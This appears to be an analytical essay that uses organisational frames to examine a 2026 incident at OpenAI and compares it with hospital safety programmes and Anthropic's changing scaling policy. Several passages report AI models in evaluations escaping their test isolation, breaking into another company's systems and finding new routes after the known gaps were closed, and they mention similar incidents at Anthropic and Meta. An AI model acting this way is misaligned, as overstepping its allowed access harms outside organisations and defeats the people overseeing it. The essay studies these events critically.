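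David Robinson describes similar pressure. He resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his decision in a 3 October essay for *The Atlantic*, which is excerpted at greater length in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He writes that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He also says he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown.

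Robinson describes a shortage of expertise in preventing accidents and a shortage of time, and fixing one may not fix the other. OpenAI could hire a former air accident investigator but give her no time to investigate, or it could slow down without learning what other industries know about preventing accidents. His account has limits, since he could easily have missed a colleague with such a background at a large company. He acknowledges hiring a public relations firm but says he alone decided to speak out. OpenAI responds that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is expanding its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

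### The October dismissals

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

All three reject OpenAI's explanation. Korbak says the company told him, without putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT staff to remove that access when she no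 longer needed it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter the three published, in which they argue that such abrupt dismissals are making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says all three former employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed "strongly" with their recommendations on monitoring and outside evaluation, and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes both accounts. OpenAI has not published details of the violations.

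The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because an employer can punish a critic for a real violation that it would overlook in someone else. An investigator could adapt the test that Reason recommends for a just culture and ask whether other people in Korbak's job would have told METR the same things. If so, the rules were probably unclear. The investigator would also need to know how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

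Even if OpenAI acted properly, colleagues who believe the dismissed researchers may become more reluctant to raise problems. The company may be unable to publish its evidence for privacy and security reasons, but it could still show the evidence to someone independent, who could tell staff whether it supported the dismissals.

One fear the three expressed in their letter was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI admitted METR as one of the four organisations for its embedded assessments.

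### Political frame: who can overrule whom

On 10 July, during the breach but before anyone at OpenAI knew about it, *Wired* reported that the company was merging its safety and research teams. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) writes that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain took over from him temporarily. The merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety staff under a research leader.

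Researchers who want to continue an experiment and safety staff who want to stop it now answer to the same person. She can settle the dispute quickly, but she also has research goals to meet, and the dispute may never reach the chief executive or the board. However, safety staff who work within research may hear about risky experiments earlier and find it easier to change them. This reorganisation came after the decisions of May and June, so it can't explain them.

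The dispute over the Preparedness team is partly about the word "disbanded". In TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson denies the *Financial Times* report and says that OpenAI has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams were taking over these subjects, as the newspaper had reported. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, now studies the implications of self-improving AI systems.

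TNW gives arguments for both readings. When the work is divided, no single team sees the whole picture, and outsiders no longer know whom to hold responsible. But colleagues may file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, whereas specialists who sit with the engineers can influence what the engineers build. The incident partly supports both arguments. The breach happened in part because knowledge stayed in one part of OpenAI, which is a reason to keep one team in charge of the overall picture. But the Preparedness team existed throughout May and June, and still nobody stopped the tests for long despite the warnings.

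Complaints about the balance of power between safety and products predate all of these changes. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of its safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI later dissolved. Robinson made a similar complaint more than two years later, when the company was organised differently, so reorganising may not have addressed the cause. However, employees who resign over safety are the most likely to think poorly of the company's approach to it, and colleagues who disagree with them seldom publish essays saying so.

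There is also evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can slow the company down. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

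This testimony is hard to interpret without knowing how long or expensive the delays were. The company's leaders may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for short, inexpensive delays. In either case, the power to delay a release could not have stopped the test that led to the breach.

The committee's duties also include overseeing how OpenAI develops models, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told it about the warnings. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Every director of the company also sits on the nonprofit's board, and Kolter is the only nonprofit director who doesn't sit on the company's board. The committee's independence is therefore less secure than its formal powers suggest. OpenAI's researchers also have some power because they are hard to replace. In July, more than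 a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development.

### Symbolic frame: "iterative deployment" and "warning shot"

OpenAI uses the term *iterative deployment* for releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. The company explained the idea in a 2025 post about its safety philosophy, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area, to arrive in one sudden leap, so it initially withheld its GPT-2 language model in 2019. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each offering lessons for making the next one safe.

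Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" in a new post's account of GPT-2, according to Fortune (2025). He thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. The dispute matters beyond GPT-2 because companies use stories about their past to teach new employees what counts as good judgement, and OpenAI's version presents its early caution as something it has outgrown.

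A culture of learning from mistakes might also help explain the on-call staff's response on 27 June. If employees believe that a company learns from its problems, they may see a model's strange behavior in a test as an interesting result rather than an emergency. This is a guess, because the on-call staff have not explained their thinking publicly.

Robinson argues more broadly that OpenAI's culture is "broken". He says trial and error guarantees periodic failures, which get larger as AI systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. His strongest point is that the failures get larger. But he contrasts these industries with trial and error too sharply, since aviation and nuclear power learned much of their caution from their own disasters. They also show that an industry can keep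 learning from errors while working to keep each one small.

By 24 July, many outsiders were calling the breach a "warning shot", and OpenAI adopted the phrase in August. The phrase can encourage people to act before something worse happens. It can also suggest that the breach was the first warning, when staff had seen three earlier ones, and that it did no real harm, although the models broke into another company. OpenAI called the incident a warning "for us and for the world", which presents the lesson as one for the industry as well as the company. But OpenAI also wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", which accepts responsibility more clearly.

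What OpenAI gave up is better evidence of what these words mean than any slogan. It paused some of its training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, at what it calls "significant cost". Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, but Not For Private Gain reports that it restarted on 28 August. The pause may have achieved its purpose by then, but outsiders cannot tell who decided to end it or on what evidence.

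### Remedies and what they leave out

This table pairs OpenAI's main organisational measures with the frames they serve. The pairings and the questions in the last column are interpretation.

| Measure | Frame | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring whenever the most capable models use tools in training or evaluations | Structural | Why staff who had already seen warnings did not stop the work |
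| A pause after a severe alert unless responders can rule out danger within 30 minutes | Structural, political | How OpenAI will treat someone who stops an expensive run by mistake |
| Rules on who can stop a run and approve restarting it | Structural, political | Who these people are, and whether a research leader can overrule them |
| A pause in training, with more staff on safety work | Human resource, political, symbolic | Whether the extra time and staff outlast the crisis |
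| More access for outside evaluators | Political | Whether employees feel free to speak to them |
| Adopting the phrase "warning shot" | Symbolic | Why the earlier warnings had so little effect |

Several measures were unfinished when OpenAI announced them. In August, it was still developing its criteria for escalation and tools to stop evaluations across the company, and it promised to clarify who would make which decisions. Observers would need to confirm that these measures were completed before judging whether they last.

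OpenAI's plan has the fewest remedies for problems in the human resource frame. It does not cover the pressure to release models on time, protection for employees who give unwelcome warnings, or the lack of colleagues from other hazardous industries. Bolman and Deal expect organisations to deal with structural and human resource problems while neglecting political and symbolic ones, but OpenAI changed who can stop a run and did little about its employees' working conditions. OpenAI may be doing more about these problems than the plan shows, since a technical report is an odd place to announce staffing changes. OpenAI also says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

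The table leaves out purely technical measures because they fit none of the frames. OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. These measures may prevent more breaches than any change to the organisation.

### Did the diagnosis need the frames?

Nobody needed the four frames to find any single fact in this diagnosis. OpenAI identified the structural problems itself, and its account covers the missing monitors, the weak escalation and the need to decide who can stop a run. Journalists and former employees revealed the emails, reorganisations and dismissals.

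The frames are more useful for connecting the facts. OpenAI presents the 30-minute rule as a procedure. Under the human resource frame, it also depends on whether a tired employee is willing to halt a costly experiment in the middle of the night. If the October dismissals have made staff more fearful, they may have weakened a rule that OpenAI announced about five weeks earlier. Neither OpenAI's account of the rule nor a news story about the dismissals would reveal that risk.

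The frames are less helpful with a misunderstanding that may have mattered more. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach "primarily as a security issue". It later concluded that, to solve hard tasks, the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones that conflicted with what their developers wanted. Responders seem to have made the same mistake on 5 July. They closed the gaps that the models had used, and the evaluations resumed two days later.

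Bolman and Deal would recognise this as a framing error, but neither "security problem" nor "misaligned model" belongs to any of their four frames. So a manager could have considered all four (structure, people, power and meaning) on 5 July and still restarted the tests. A systems-theoretic accident analysis, which traces how a system's controls fail, might have been more likely to expose the mistake.

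A diagnosis of one company can also exaggerate the importance of that company's culture. Not For Private Gain points out that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after someone accidentally left them in environments without proper isolation. It describes OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious. But if similar incidents happen at companies with different leaders and values, some of the causes are probably industry-wide, such as competition or common testing methods.

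The decision of 27 June shows how easily one fact can fit every frame. Each reading would need different evidence to support it:

- **Structural:** The on-call staff had no rule for when to stop an evaluation. Their written instructions from June would show whether this is true.
- **Human resource:** They knew about network security but had little training in how models can misbehave, or they were too busy to look further. Training records and work schedules would help to establish this.
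- **Political:** Stopping would have delayed results that a powerful colleague was waiting for. Messages about the release schedule might reveal who was waiting.
- **Symbolic:** Strange behaviour had become so common that it no longer seemed alarming. One OpenAI employee's remark that "related incidents have been happening for a while" fits this reading, but interviews would be a better test.

All four explanations may be true, but they are not equally useful to OpenAI. If the staff had no rule, the new one may be enough. If they noticed the danger but expected trouble for stopping the run, a new rule will help only once they believe the company will support them. The quickest way to find out would be for someone they trust to ask what they thought would happen if they stopped the run.

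## Do safety practices last longer when several frames change together?

In 2004 a safety programme in Michigan's intensive care units began asking nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step while inserting a catheter, which gave them a choice much like the one OpenAI's on-call staff faced. *Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) reports that some nurses did not want their "heads bitten off". The programme combined the rule with training, support from hospital executives and a campaign to change what staff believed about infections. Infection rates fell by about two-thirds and were still low three years later.

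Bolman and Deal would expect safety practices to last longer when several frames change together, because they hold that changes using only one or two frames usually fail. Hospitals are a good place to check this, since they count infections and researchers have followed some programmes for years. The Michigan results fit the claim, but when England tried to repeat them, infections also fell in hospitals that had not yet joined the programme.

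### The Michigan programme

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that runs into a large vein, with its tip close to the heart. Doctors use it to give drugs and fluids, but it can let bacteria into the blood. At the time, these catheters caused an estimated 80,000 bloodstream infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The programme promoted five practices that the national public health agency already recommended. Doctors were to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter in the groin, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

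Each unit put the supplies on one trolley and used a checklist. A nurse watched the doctor and could stop the procedure if the doctor missed a step, except in an emergency. Before starting on catheters, the units had begun a broader safety programme in which staff looked for defects in care and worked with a senior executive. Team leaders joined regular conference calls, attended statewide meetings twice a year and received their unit's infection figures.

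Some of the work was administrative. At the start, only 19 per cent of the hospitals had chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The programme's leaders wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 84 per cent of the hospitals did.

*Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues, 2010) followed the units for three years. The rates below are infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. The last column compares each period with the baseline after allowing for hospital size and teaching status.

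| Time after the change | Units reporting | Mean rate | Median rate | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 0–3 months | 95 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 16–18 months | 95 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 34–36 months | 85 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.34 |

The fall in the mean probably overstates the improvement. The baseline mean is almost three times the median, so a few units with very high rates must have pulled it up. The adjusted ratio, which implies a fall of 66 per cent, is a better guide. Nearly half the units also had no baseline figures, mostly because they started the programme straight away. However, the 43 units that reported throughout showed much the same pattern.

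The programme's federal grant ended after the first 18 months. Units were then supposed to keep their teams, teach the practices to new staff and go on reporting infections. They also had to pay the state hospital association a fee to stay in the wider collaboration. Thirteen units declined and 90 stayed. Among those 90, the infection rate did not change significantly over the next 18 months. AHRQ PSNet's *Sustaining reductions in central line-associated bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2017) summarises a later analysis, which found that infections continued to decline through 2013.

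Few safety programmes have a record this long, but it covers infections rather than what staff did. Pronovost and colleagues had no money to check whether units kept up each practice, though nearly all units said informally that they did. Hospitals also had a financial reason to persist, because the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan paid them for submitting their data in the first year and for low infection rates after that.

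### Why it may have worked

Dixon-Woods and colleagues call it a myth that a simple checklist saved these patients, though newspapers and hospital managers liked the idea. They fear that hospitals will copy the checklist without everything that made people use it, and won't understand why nothing improves.

In their account, the programme spread partly because hospitals did not want to be left out. Forty units signed up at first, and others asked to join as they heard about it. Staff from the participating units then got to know one another. Up to 500 people attended the residential workshops, where teams described what had gone wrong and how they dealt with colleagues who refused to cooperate.

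The leaders also had to persuade doctors that there was a problem. Many intensive care staff saw infections as a normal part of treating very sick people. At the workshops they heard about Josie King, an eighteen-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. They also saw how much infection rates varied between units, which made it harder to believe that high rates were unavoidable.

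Even the practical measures had social effects. The trolley saved time and showed staff that the hospital was willing to spend money on infection control. The checklist reminded doctors of the five practices and gave nurses a recognised reason to correct a doctor who missed one. Each unit could compare its infection rate with anonymous figures from the others, and many kept a public count of weeks without an infection.

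Finally, the programme used some coercion. If a unit failed to submit its data, the programme's leaders contacted the hospital's chief executive, and they were prepared to ask the unit to leave the programme. Nurses could telephone the leaders if a doctor refused to stop. No nurse ever did, but some found that threatening to call was enough to make the doctor stop.

Much of this was not in the original plan, including the phone calls from nurses and the cocktail hour at the workshops. Dixon-Woods and colleagues reconstructed it afterwards by interviewing the programme's leaders, two of whom co-wrote the paper. No researchers had observed the wards during the programme. The explanation is plausible and detailed, but it depends heavily on the memories of people who had reason to be proud of the result.

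Neither the leaders nor Dixon-Woods and colleagues used Bolman and Deal's frames, so the following sorting is an interpretation.

| Frame | Parts of the programme | What might have happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Checklist, stocked trolley, monthly infection counts | Doctors forget steps or lack supplies |
| Human resource | Training, coaching, freedom for each unit to write its own checklist | Staff lack the skills or resent an outsider's list |
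| Political | Nurses' authority to stop doctors, with backing from executives and programme leaders | Doctors ignore the nurses |
| Symbolic | Josie King's story, counts of infection-free weeks | Staff continue to regard infections as inevitable |

The last column is guesswork, because nobody ran the programme with one of the listed components left out. The rows also overlap, since the checklist trained people, shifted power towards nurses and became something of a ritual.

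When Pronovost and colleagues asked units what had sustained their results, the answers also covered several frames. Staff mentioned infection data they trusted, senior leaders who provided resources, a firm belief that infections were preventable, and a goal that hospitals shared instead of competing over. The researchers did not test whether units with these advantages did better than units without them.

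### The English repeat

From 2009 to 2011, a government agency ran a programme called *Matching Michigan* in more than 200 English intensive care units. It recommended largely the same practices as Michigan had used. In adult units, the mean infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, close to the 1.4 that Michigan had first reported.

The programme added little detectable benefit to an improvement already under way, though it had seemed to work. Units joined in four groups at different times, which allowed a closer check. Each group started with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after training, so units were improving just as fast while they waited. Infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, were also falling.

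For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were taking part in the Matching Michigan programme. Staff on one unit said the programme had transformed their care. On five others it had strengthened existing efforts, and on the remaining 11 it had made little difference.

The government had pressed English hospitals for years to reduce infections, and the catheter practices had been official policy since 2007. Many staff saw the new programme as one more order from above. On one unit, somebody crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Units sent staff to two training events and then had little contact with one another, so most believed their own practices were normal.

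Most units adopted the programme's data collection but neglected its measures to change culture. Only three of the 17 units distributed the safety survey, and only three displayed their infection rates for staff to see. Eight understood that the checklist was for use during the procedure, but only two consistently used it then. One junior doctor described having to insert catheters wearing only a pair of gloves because the senior doctor did it that way, and a trainee who objected could expect a miserable day.

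In the transformed unit, by contrast, staff were shocked to discover that their infection rate was high, and a young senior doctor used this to win over his colleagues. He chose experienced nurses as observers because they would be more confident about interrupting. He also had them observe senior doctors, so that juniors could see that the rules applied to everybody. In terms of the frames, he added political and symbolic changes to a structural one. Anyone with the authority to stop a powerful colleague worries about what will happen afterwards, and he addressed that worry too.

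This unit supports Bolman and Deal's claim, but the national figures make it harder to defend. English hospitals reduced infections without most of the features that supposedly explained Michigan's success. Dixon-Woods and colleagues conclude that hospitals can reach good practice by several routes. One route may have been years of rules, targets and inspections, which staff found harsh. A supporter of the four-frame model could reply that this pressure was political as well as structural. Even so, it was very different from the participation and shared meaning that Bolman and Deal recommend.

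Some of the improvement may also reflect how hospitals measured infections. Evaluators who examined 17 English units found that some took eight times as many blood samples for testing as others. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections. England began to build a standard national surveillance system only in 2011, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

### Other programmes

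An American roll-out of the Michigan approach reached 1,071 intensive care units. *Eliminating central line associated bloodstream infections* (2013) reports that their mean infection rate fell from 1.96 to 1.15 per 1,000 catheter days within 18 months. The study had no comparison group, so given the English experience, this is weak evidence that the programme caused the fall.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues' English paper cites two controlled studies that are more persuasive. In the first, deaths in hospital fell more at 95 Michigan hospitals than at 364 others in the surrounding region, although deaths within 30 days did not fall more. In the second, a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. The whole package therefore probably works in some settings, but neither study compared it with a smaller one.

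Programmes that try to change an entire hospital have a mixed record. Clay-Williams, Nosrati and colleagues (2014) screened about 1,000 articles for *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes* and found only six studies that met their criteria. Four reported significantly better results for patients. Outcomes improved in studies that measured them at least two years after the change began, so shorter studies may miss benefits that take longer to appear.

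The two studies without clear benefits are the most relevant to the four frames. Both tested British programmes with many components and had comparison hospitals. In the first programme, vital signs monitoring and one measure of how staff saw their organisation improved. In the second, one such measure got worse. Organisers had picked hospitals that seemed likely to succeed, which makes the small gains more disappointing. Combining many changes evidently does not guarantee success.

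The review also includes a children's hospital that worked on its safety culture for four years. Serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient days, and the average time between them rose from 19 days to 55. But the hospital's scores on a safety culture survey got worse before they improved.

Scores may have dropped early on because staff resented the extra work, began to notice problems they used to accept, or became more honest about problems they already knew about. A manager who judged the programme by its first survey might have cancelled it. There was no comparison hospital, and other safety projects were probably running at the same time, so the culture programme may not have caused all of the later improvement.

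Outside medicine, the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) cites Alcoa, an aluminium producer that combined a remarkable safety record with high profits from 1989 to 2000. Its leader, Paul O'Neill, reportedly said, "Safety should never be a priority. It should be a prerequisite." A prerequisite must be met even when money is short and a company reorders its priorities. Because O'Neill was in charge throughout this long period, we can't tell from Alcoa's record whether its practices would have survived a leader who cared less about safety.

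### Why these studies can't settle the question

To support Bolman and Deal, a study would have to show that changes in several frames last longer when made together than when made separately. None of these studies was designed to test this.

In Michigan, the components were introduced together, and Pronovost and colleagues wrote in 2006 that they could not determine how much each one mattered. Critics of the culture-based explanation note that chlorhexidine and full sterile drapes have produced similar reductions by themselves. If a hospital buys only chlorhexidine, doctors will use it whatever they believe about infections. The stories and workshops may have helped persuade hospitals to buy it, or may have contributed very little.

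Motivated hospitals are also more likely to volunteer. In Michigan, every team wanted to start and to choose its own date, so the researchers could not assign dates at random. Infections might have fallen anyway in a hospital whose chief executive was willing to sign a letter of commitment. The English study also found improvement outside the program, which makes the program's own effect harder to isolate.

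Two smaller studies come closer to testing a single change. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* describes a programme that relied on education. There were four infections in the year before it began, none in the first full year afterwards, and one a year for the next three years. A difference of one infection a year could be chance, so this is weak evidence that training fades when nothing supports it.

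Papadimos, Hensely and colleagues (2008), in *Intensivist supervision of resident-placed central venous catheters*, studied a surgical unit that made sterile barriers compulsory in 2003 but did not have intensive care specialists supervise catheter placement that year. They concluded that later supervision was important in reinforcing the rule. This is closer to the comparison needed, but the study is retrospective and covers only one unit, where the rule came before supervision. Supervision is also arguably another structural measure, so even a clear result would reveal little about combining frames.

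A better test could start with a few hundred hospital units that all want to improve. Researchers would randomly give some of them a checklist, some a guarantee that executives will back any nurse who stops a doctor, some both, and some neither. Suppose that three years later staff still follow the practices in 30 per cent of the units that got neither, 50 per cent of those with the checklist and 40 per cent of those with the guarantee. If the benefits simply add up, the figure for units with both should be 60 per cent. A figure of 80 per cent would suggest that the two measures strengthen each other. (These numbers are invented.)

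Such a trial would still need several precautions:

- Every group should get the same amount of money and attention, or the combined programme may win because it is bigger.
- Observers who don't know which group a unit belongs to should watch what staff do, since infection counts depend on testing.
- The researchers should decide beforehand which frame each measure belongs to.
- The trial should continue through the end of its funding and, ideally, some changes of leader.

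Testing coordination would require one more group, in which units receive both measures from separate offices that never consulted each other. Researchers could compare these units with those that received both measures as part of a single plan. Without the extra group, they would learn whether two measures work better than one, but not whether planning them together matters. Testing every combination of all four frames would require 16 groups, which may be why nobody seems to have tried.

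### Would the lessons transfer to AI?

We might learn little about AI developers even from a perfect hospital trial. The researcher David Manheim argues that safety culture is essential for AI developers but unusually hard for them to build. He gives several reasons, and the incidents of 2026 are relevant to each.

He first points out that a safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which the AI field lacks. But Michigan's doctors did not agree at first either. Many thought infections were unavoidable until the programme changed their minds with stories and data. AI developers could likewise begin with a hazard that is easy to agree on. Someone who doubts that AI could threaten humanity can still accept that a model in a test should not break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's models did in July.

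The same incident also supports Manheim, because OpenAI at first treated it mainly as a security problem. Staff who agree that something went wrong can still disagree about what kind of danger it was, and so about how to fix it. Michigan's hospitals had an easier task, because everyone could count infections and good evidence already existed for the five practices.

Manheim's second argument is that people pay more attention to a danger when they meet it often or might suffer from it themselves. Most AI risks, he writes, are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. The harm falls on others in hospitals too, since it is patients who get the infections. Josie King's story mattered partly because it made staff feel a harm they would otherwise have known only as a statistic.

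Smaller AI failures are no longer rare either, as the warnings before OpenAI's breach and the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta show. Developers could count such events and discuss them every month, much as hospitals do with infections. But a company that doesn't monitor its tests will count very few incidents, so an honest programme might make its record look worse before it looks better, as happened at the children's hospital.

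Manheim's worry about the most serious failures still applies when small failures are frequent. Staff can learn from an escape that causes limited damage, but they can also conclude that escapes are not very harmful. Measures that reduce minor incidents also may not prevent a catastrophe that develops differently.

His third argument is that most safety cultures grow around routines, such as checklists and drills for known dangers, which don't suit many AI risks. He contrasts AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where he thinks everyone understands that work will stop if there is a safety problem. He overrates hospitals, though. Michigan's nurses needed a phone number to call before some doctors would stop, and English trainees were still inserting catheters with gloves as their only protection.

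The events of 2026 suggest that AI developers do more repeated work than Manheim's argument implies. Staff start evaluations, respond to alerts and decide whether to restart after a problem. Before each test, they could use a checklist to confirm that the environment is isolated, that a monitor is running and who has authority to stop the run. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts already resembles the nurse's power to interrupt. To make the rule work, managers could borrow from the English unit that changed most and begin by letting junior staff halt a senior researcher's experiment.

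Manheim suggests that developers use risk analysis, audits and deliberate attempts to make systems fail to look for dangers that haven't appeared yet. He adds that audits help most where people already care about safety, and can otherwise turn into box-ticking. Hospitals have had this problem. One of the 27 patient-safety experts whom Hibbert, Stewart and colleagues interviewed for *Improving patient safety governance and systems through learning from successes and failures* (2023) described organisations that "cram for an exam" before an inspection and struggle to keep up the work afterwards. An annual review of an AI developer could have the same effect, and unannounced visits might reduce it.

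Manheim's doubt about routines is strongest where the hazard keeps changing. Handwashing works about as well this year as last year, and bacteria do not learn to get around the checklist. But after responders closed the routes they knew about, OpenAI's models found another way out within days. A developer could follow its checklist perfectly for years and still be unsafe if nobody is responsible for checking whether it still fits the models.

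## What happened to Anthropic's safety commitments as the company grew?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a policy. Over the same period, the company's staff grew to more than 5,000 and its shares went on sale to the public. Comparing the nine versions shows which commitments lasted as the commercial stakes rose.

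### The promise to pause

The first policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic says it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because nobody yet knew what models at those levels would need.

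Anthropic had to stop development if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund quote its promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. They also point to an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any rival that was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause therefore already depended on competitors 16 months before the policy's major rewrite.

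Anthropic also narrowed a security rule in May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3. It removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Its argument was reasonable, since the main danger was that many users would misuse the model, and few employees could steal it, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

### The rewrite of February 2026

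On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, a threshold in its safety policy defined as the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The company published a report on that risk anyway. Two weeks after the announcement, it removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

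The table compares the earlier policy, as Williams and Freund and the company's change log describe it, with the wording of version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted in July 2026.

| Practice | Before the rewrite | Version 3.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Required since 2023 | "We will maintain the position" | Kept |
| Anonymous reporting of violations | Available to staff | "anonymous or identified reports" | Kept |
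| ASL-3 protections | Active since May 2025 | "maintain or improve" | Kept |
| Pausing when safeguards fall short | Promised, with an escape clause | "we would strongly consider pausing" | Loosened |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected at higher capability levels | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Now a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Added, not binding |
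| Risk Reports on all public models | Separate reports on particular models | "every 3-6 months" | Added |
| Outside review of risk reports | Some expert input | Required for very capable models with heavily redacted reports, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it | Added, compulsory only in these cases |
| Response to competitors | Could lower safeguards if rivals had weaker ones | Will try to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost | Reversed |

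The last row shows a change in Anthropic's starting point. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less. It now begins with more modest ones and raises them if rivals do more. It also promises that if it has a clear lead, or if every close competitor already has strong safeguards, it will delay its most capable models until they are safe enough.

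These promises would be hard to trigger. The first requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but companies keep their unreleased models secret. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the promises' benefits and drawbacks are both "pretty low".

The officer, the reporting channel and the ASL-3 protections have lasted. The protections are the most impressive of the three, because they sometimes block legitimate customers and teams across the company have to keep them running every day. Anthropic deliberately changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so its promise to pause was never tested.

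Anthropic could still pause work after dropping the promise. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that after Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in the summer of 2026, the company paused some evaluations while it improved its monitoring. Pausing those evaluations was a much smaller sacrifice than halting the training or release of a major model.

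### Small changes since

Four smaller revisions followed between April and July, tightening the policy in some ways and loosening it in others. In April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's separate oversight body, gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewer. This tightened the policy, because version 3.0 had required the company only to consult the Trust about reviewers.

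In version 3.0, Anthropic required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each Risk Report. Version 3.4 still requires comprehensive internal feedback but no longer requires it to come from separate reviewers. The change log describes a revision to how the company uses feedback as mostly a clarification. The same people may still review the reports, but an employee could no longer cite the policy to insist on separate reviewers.

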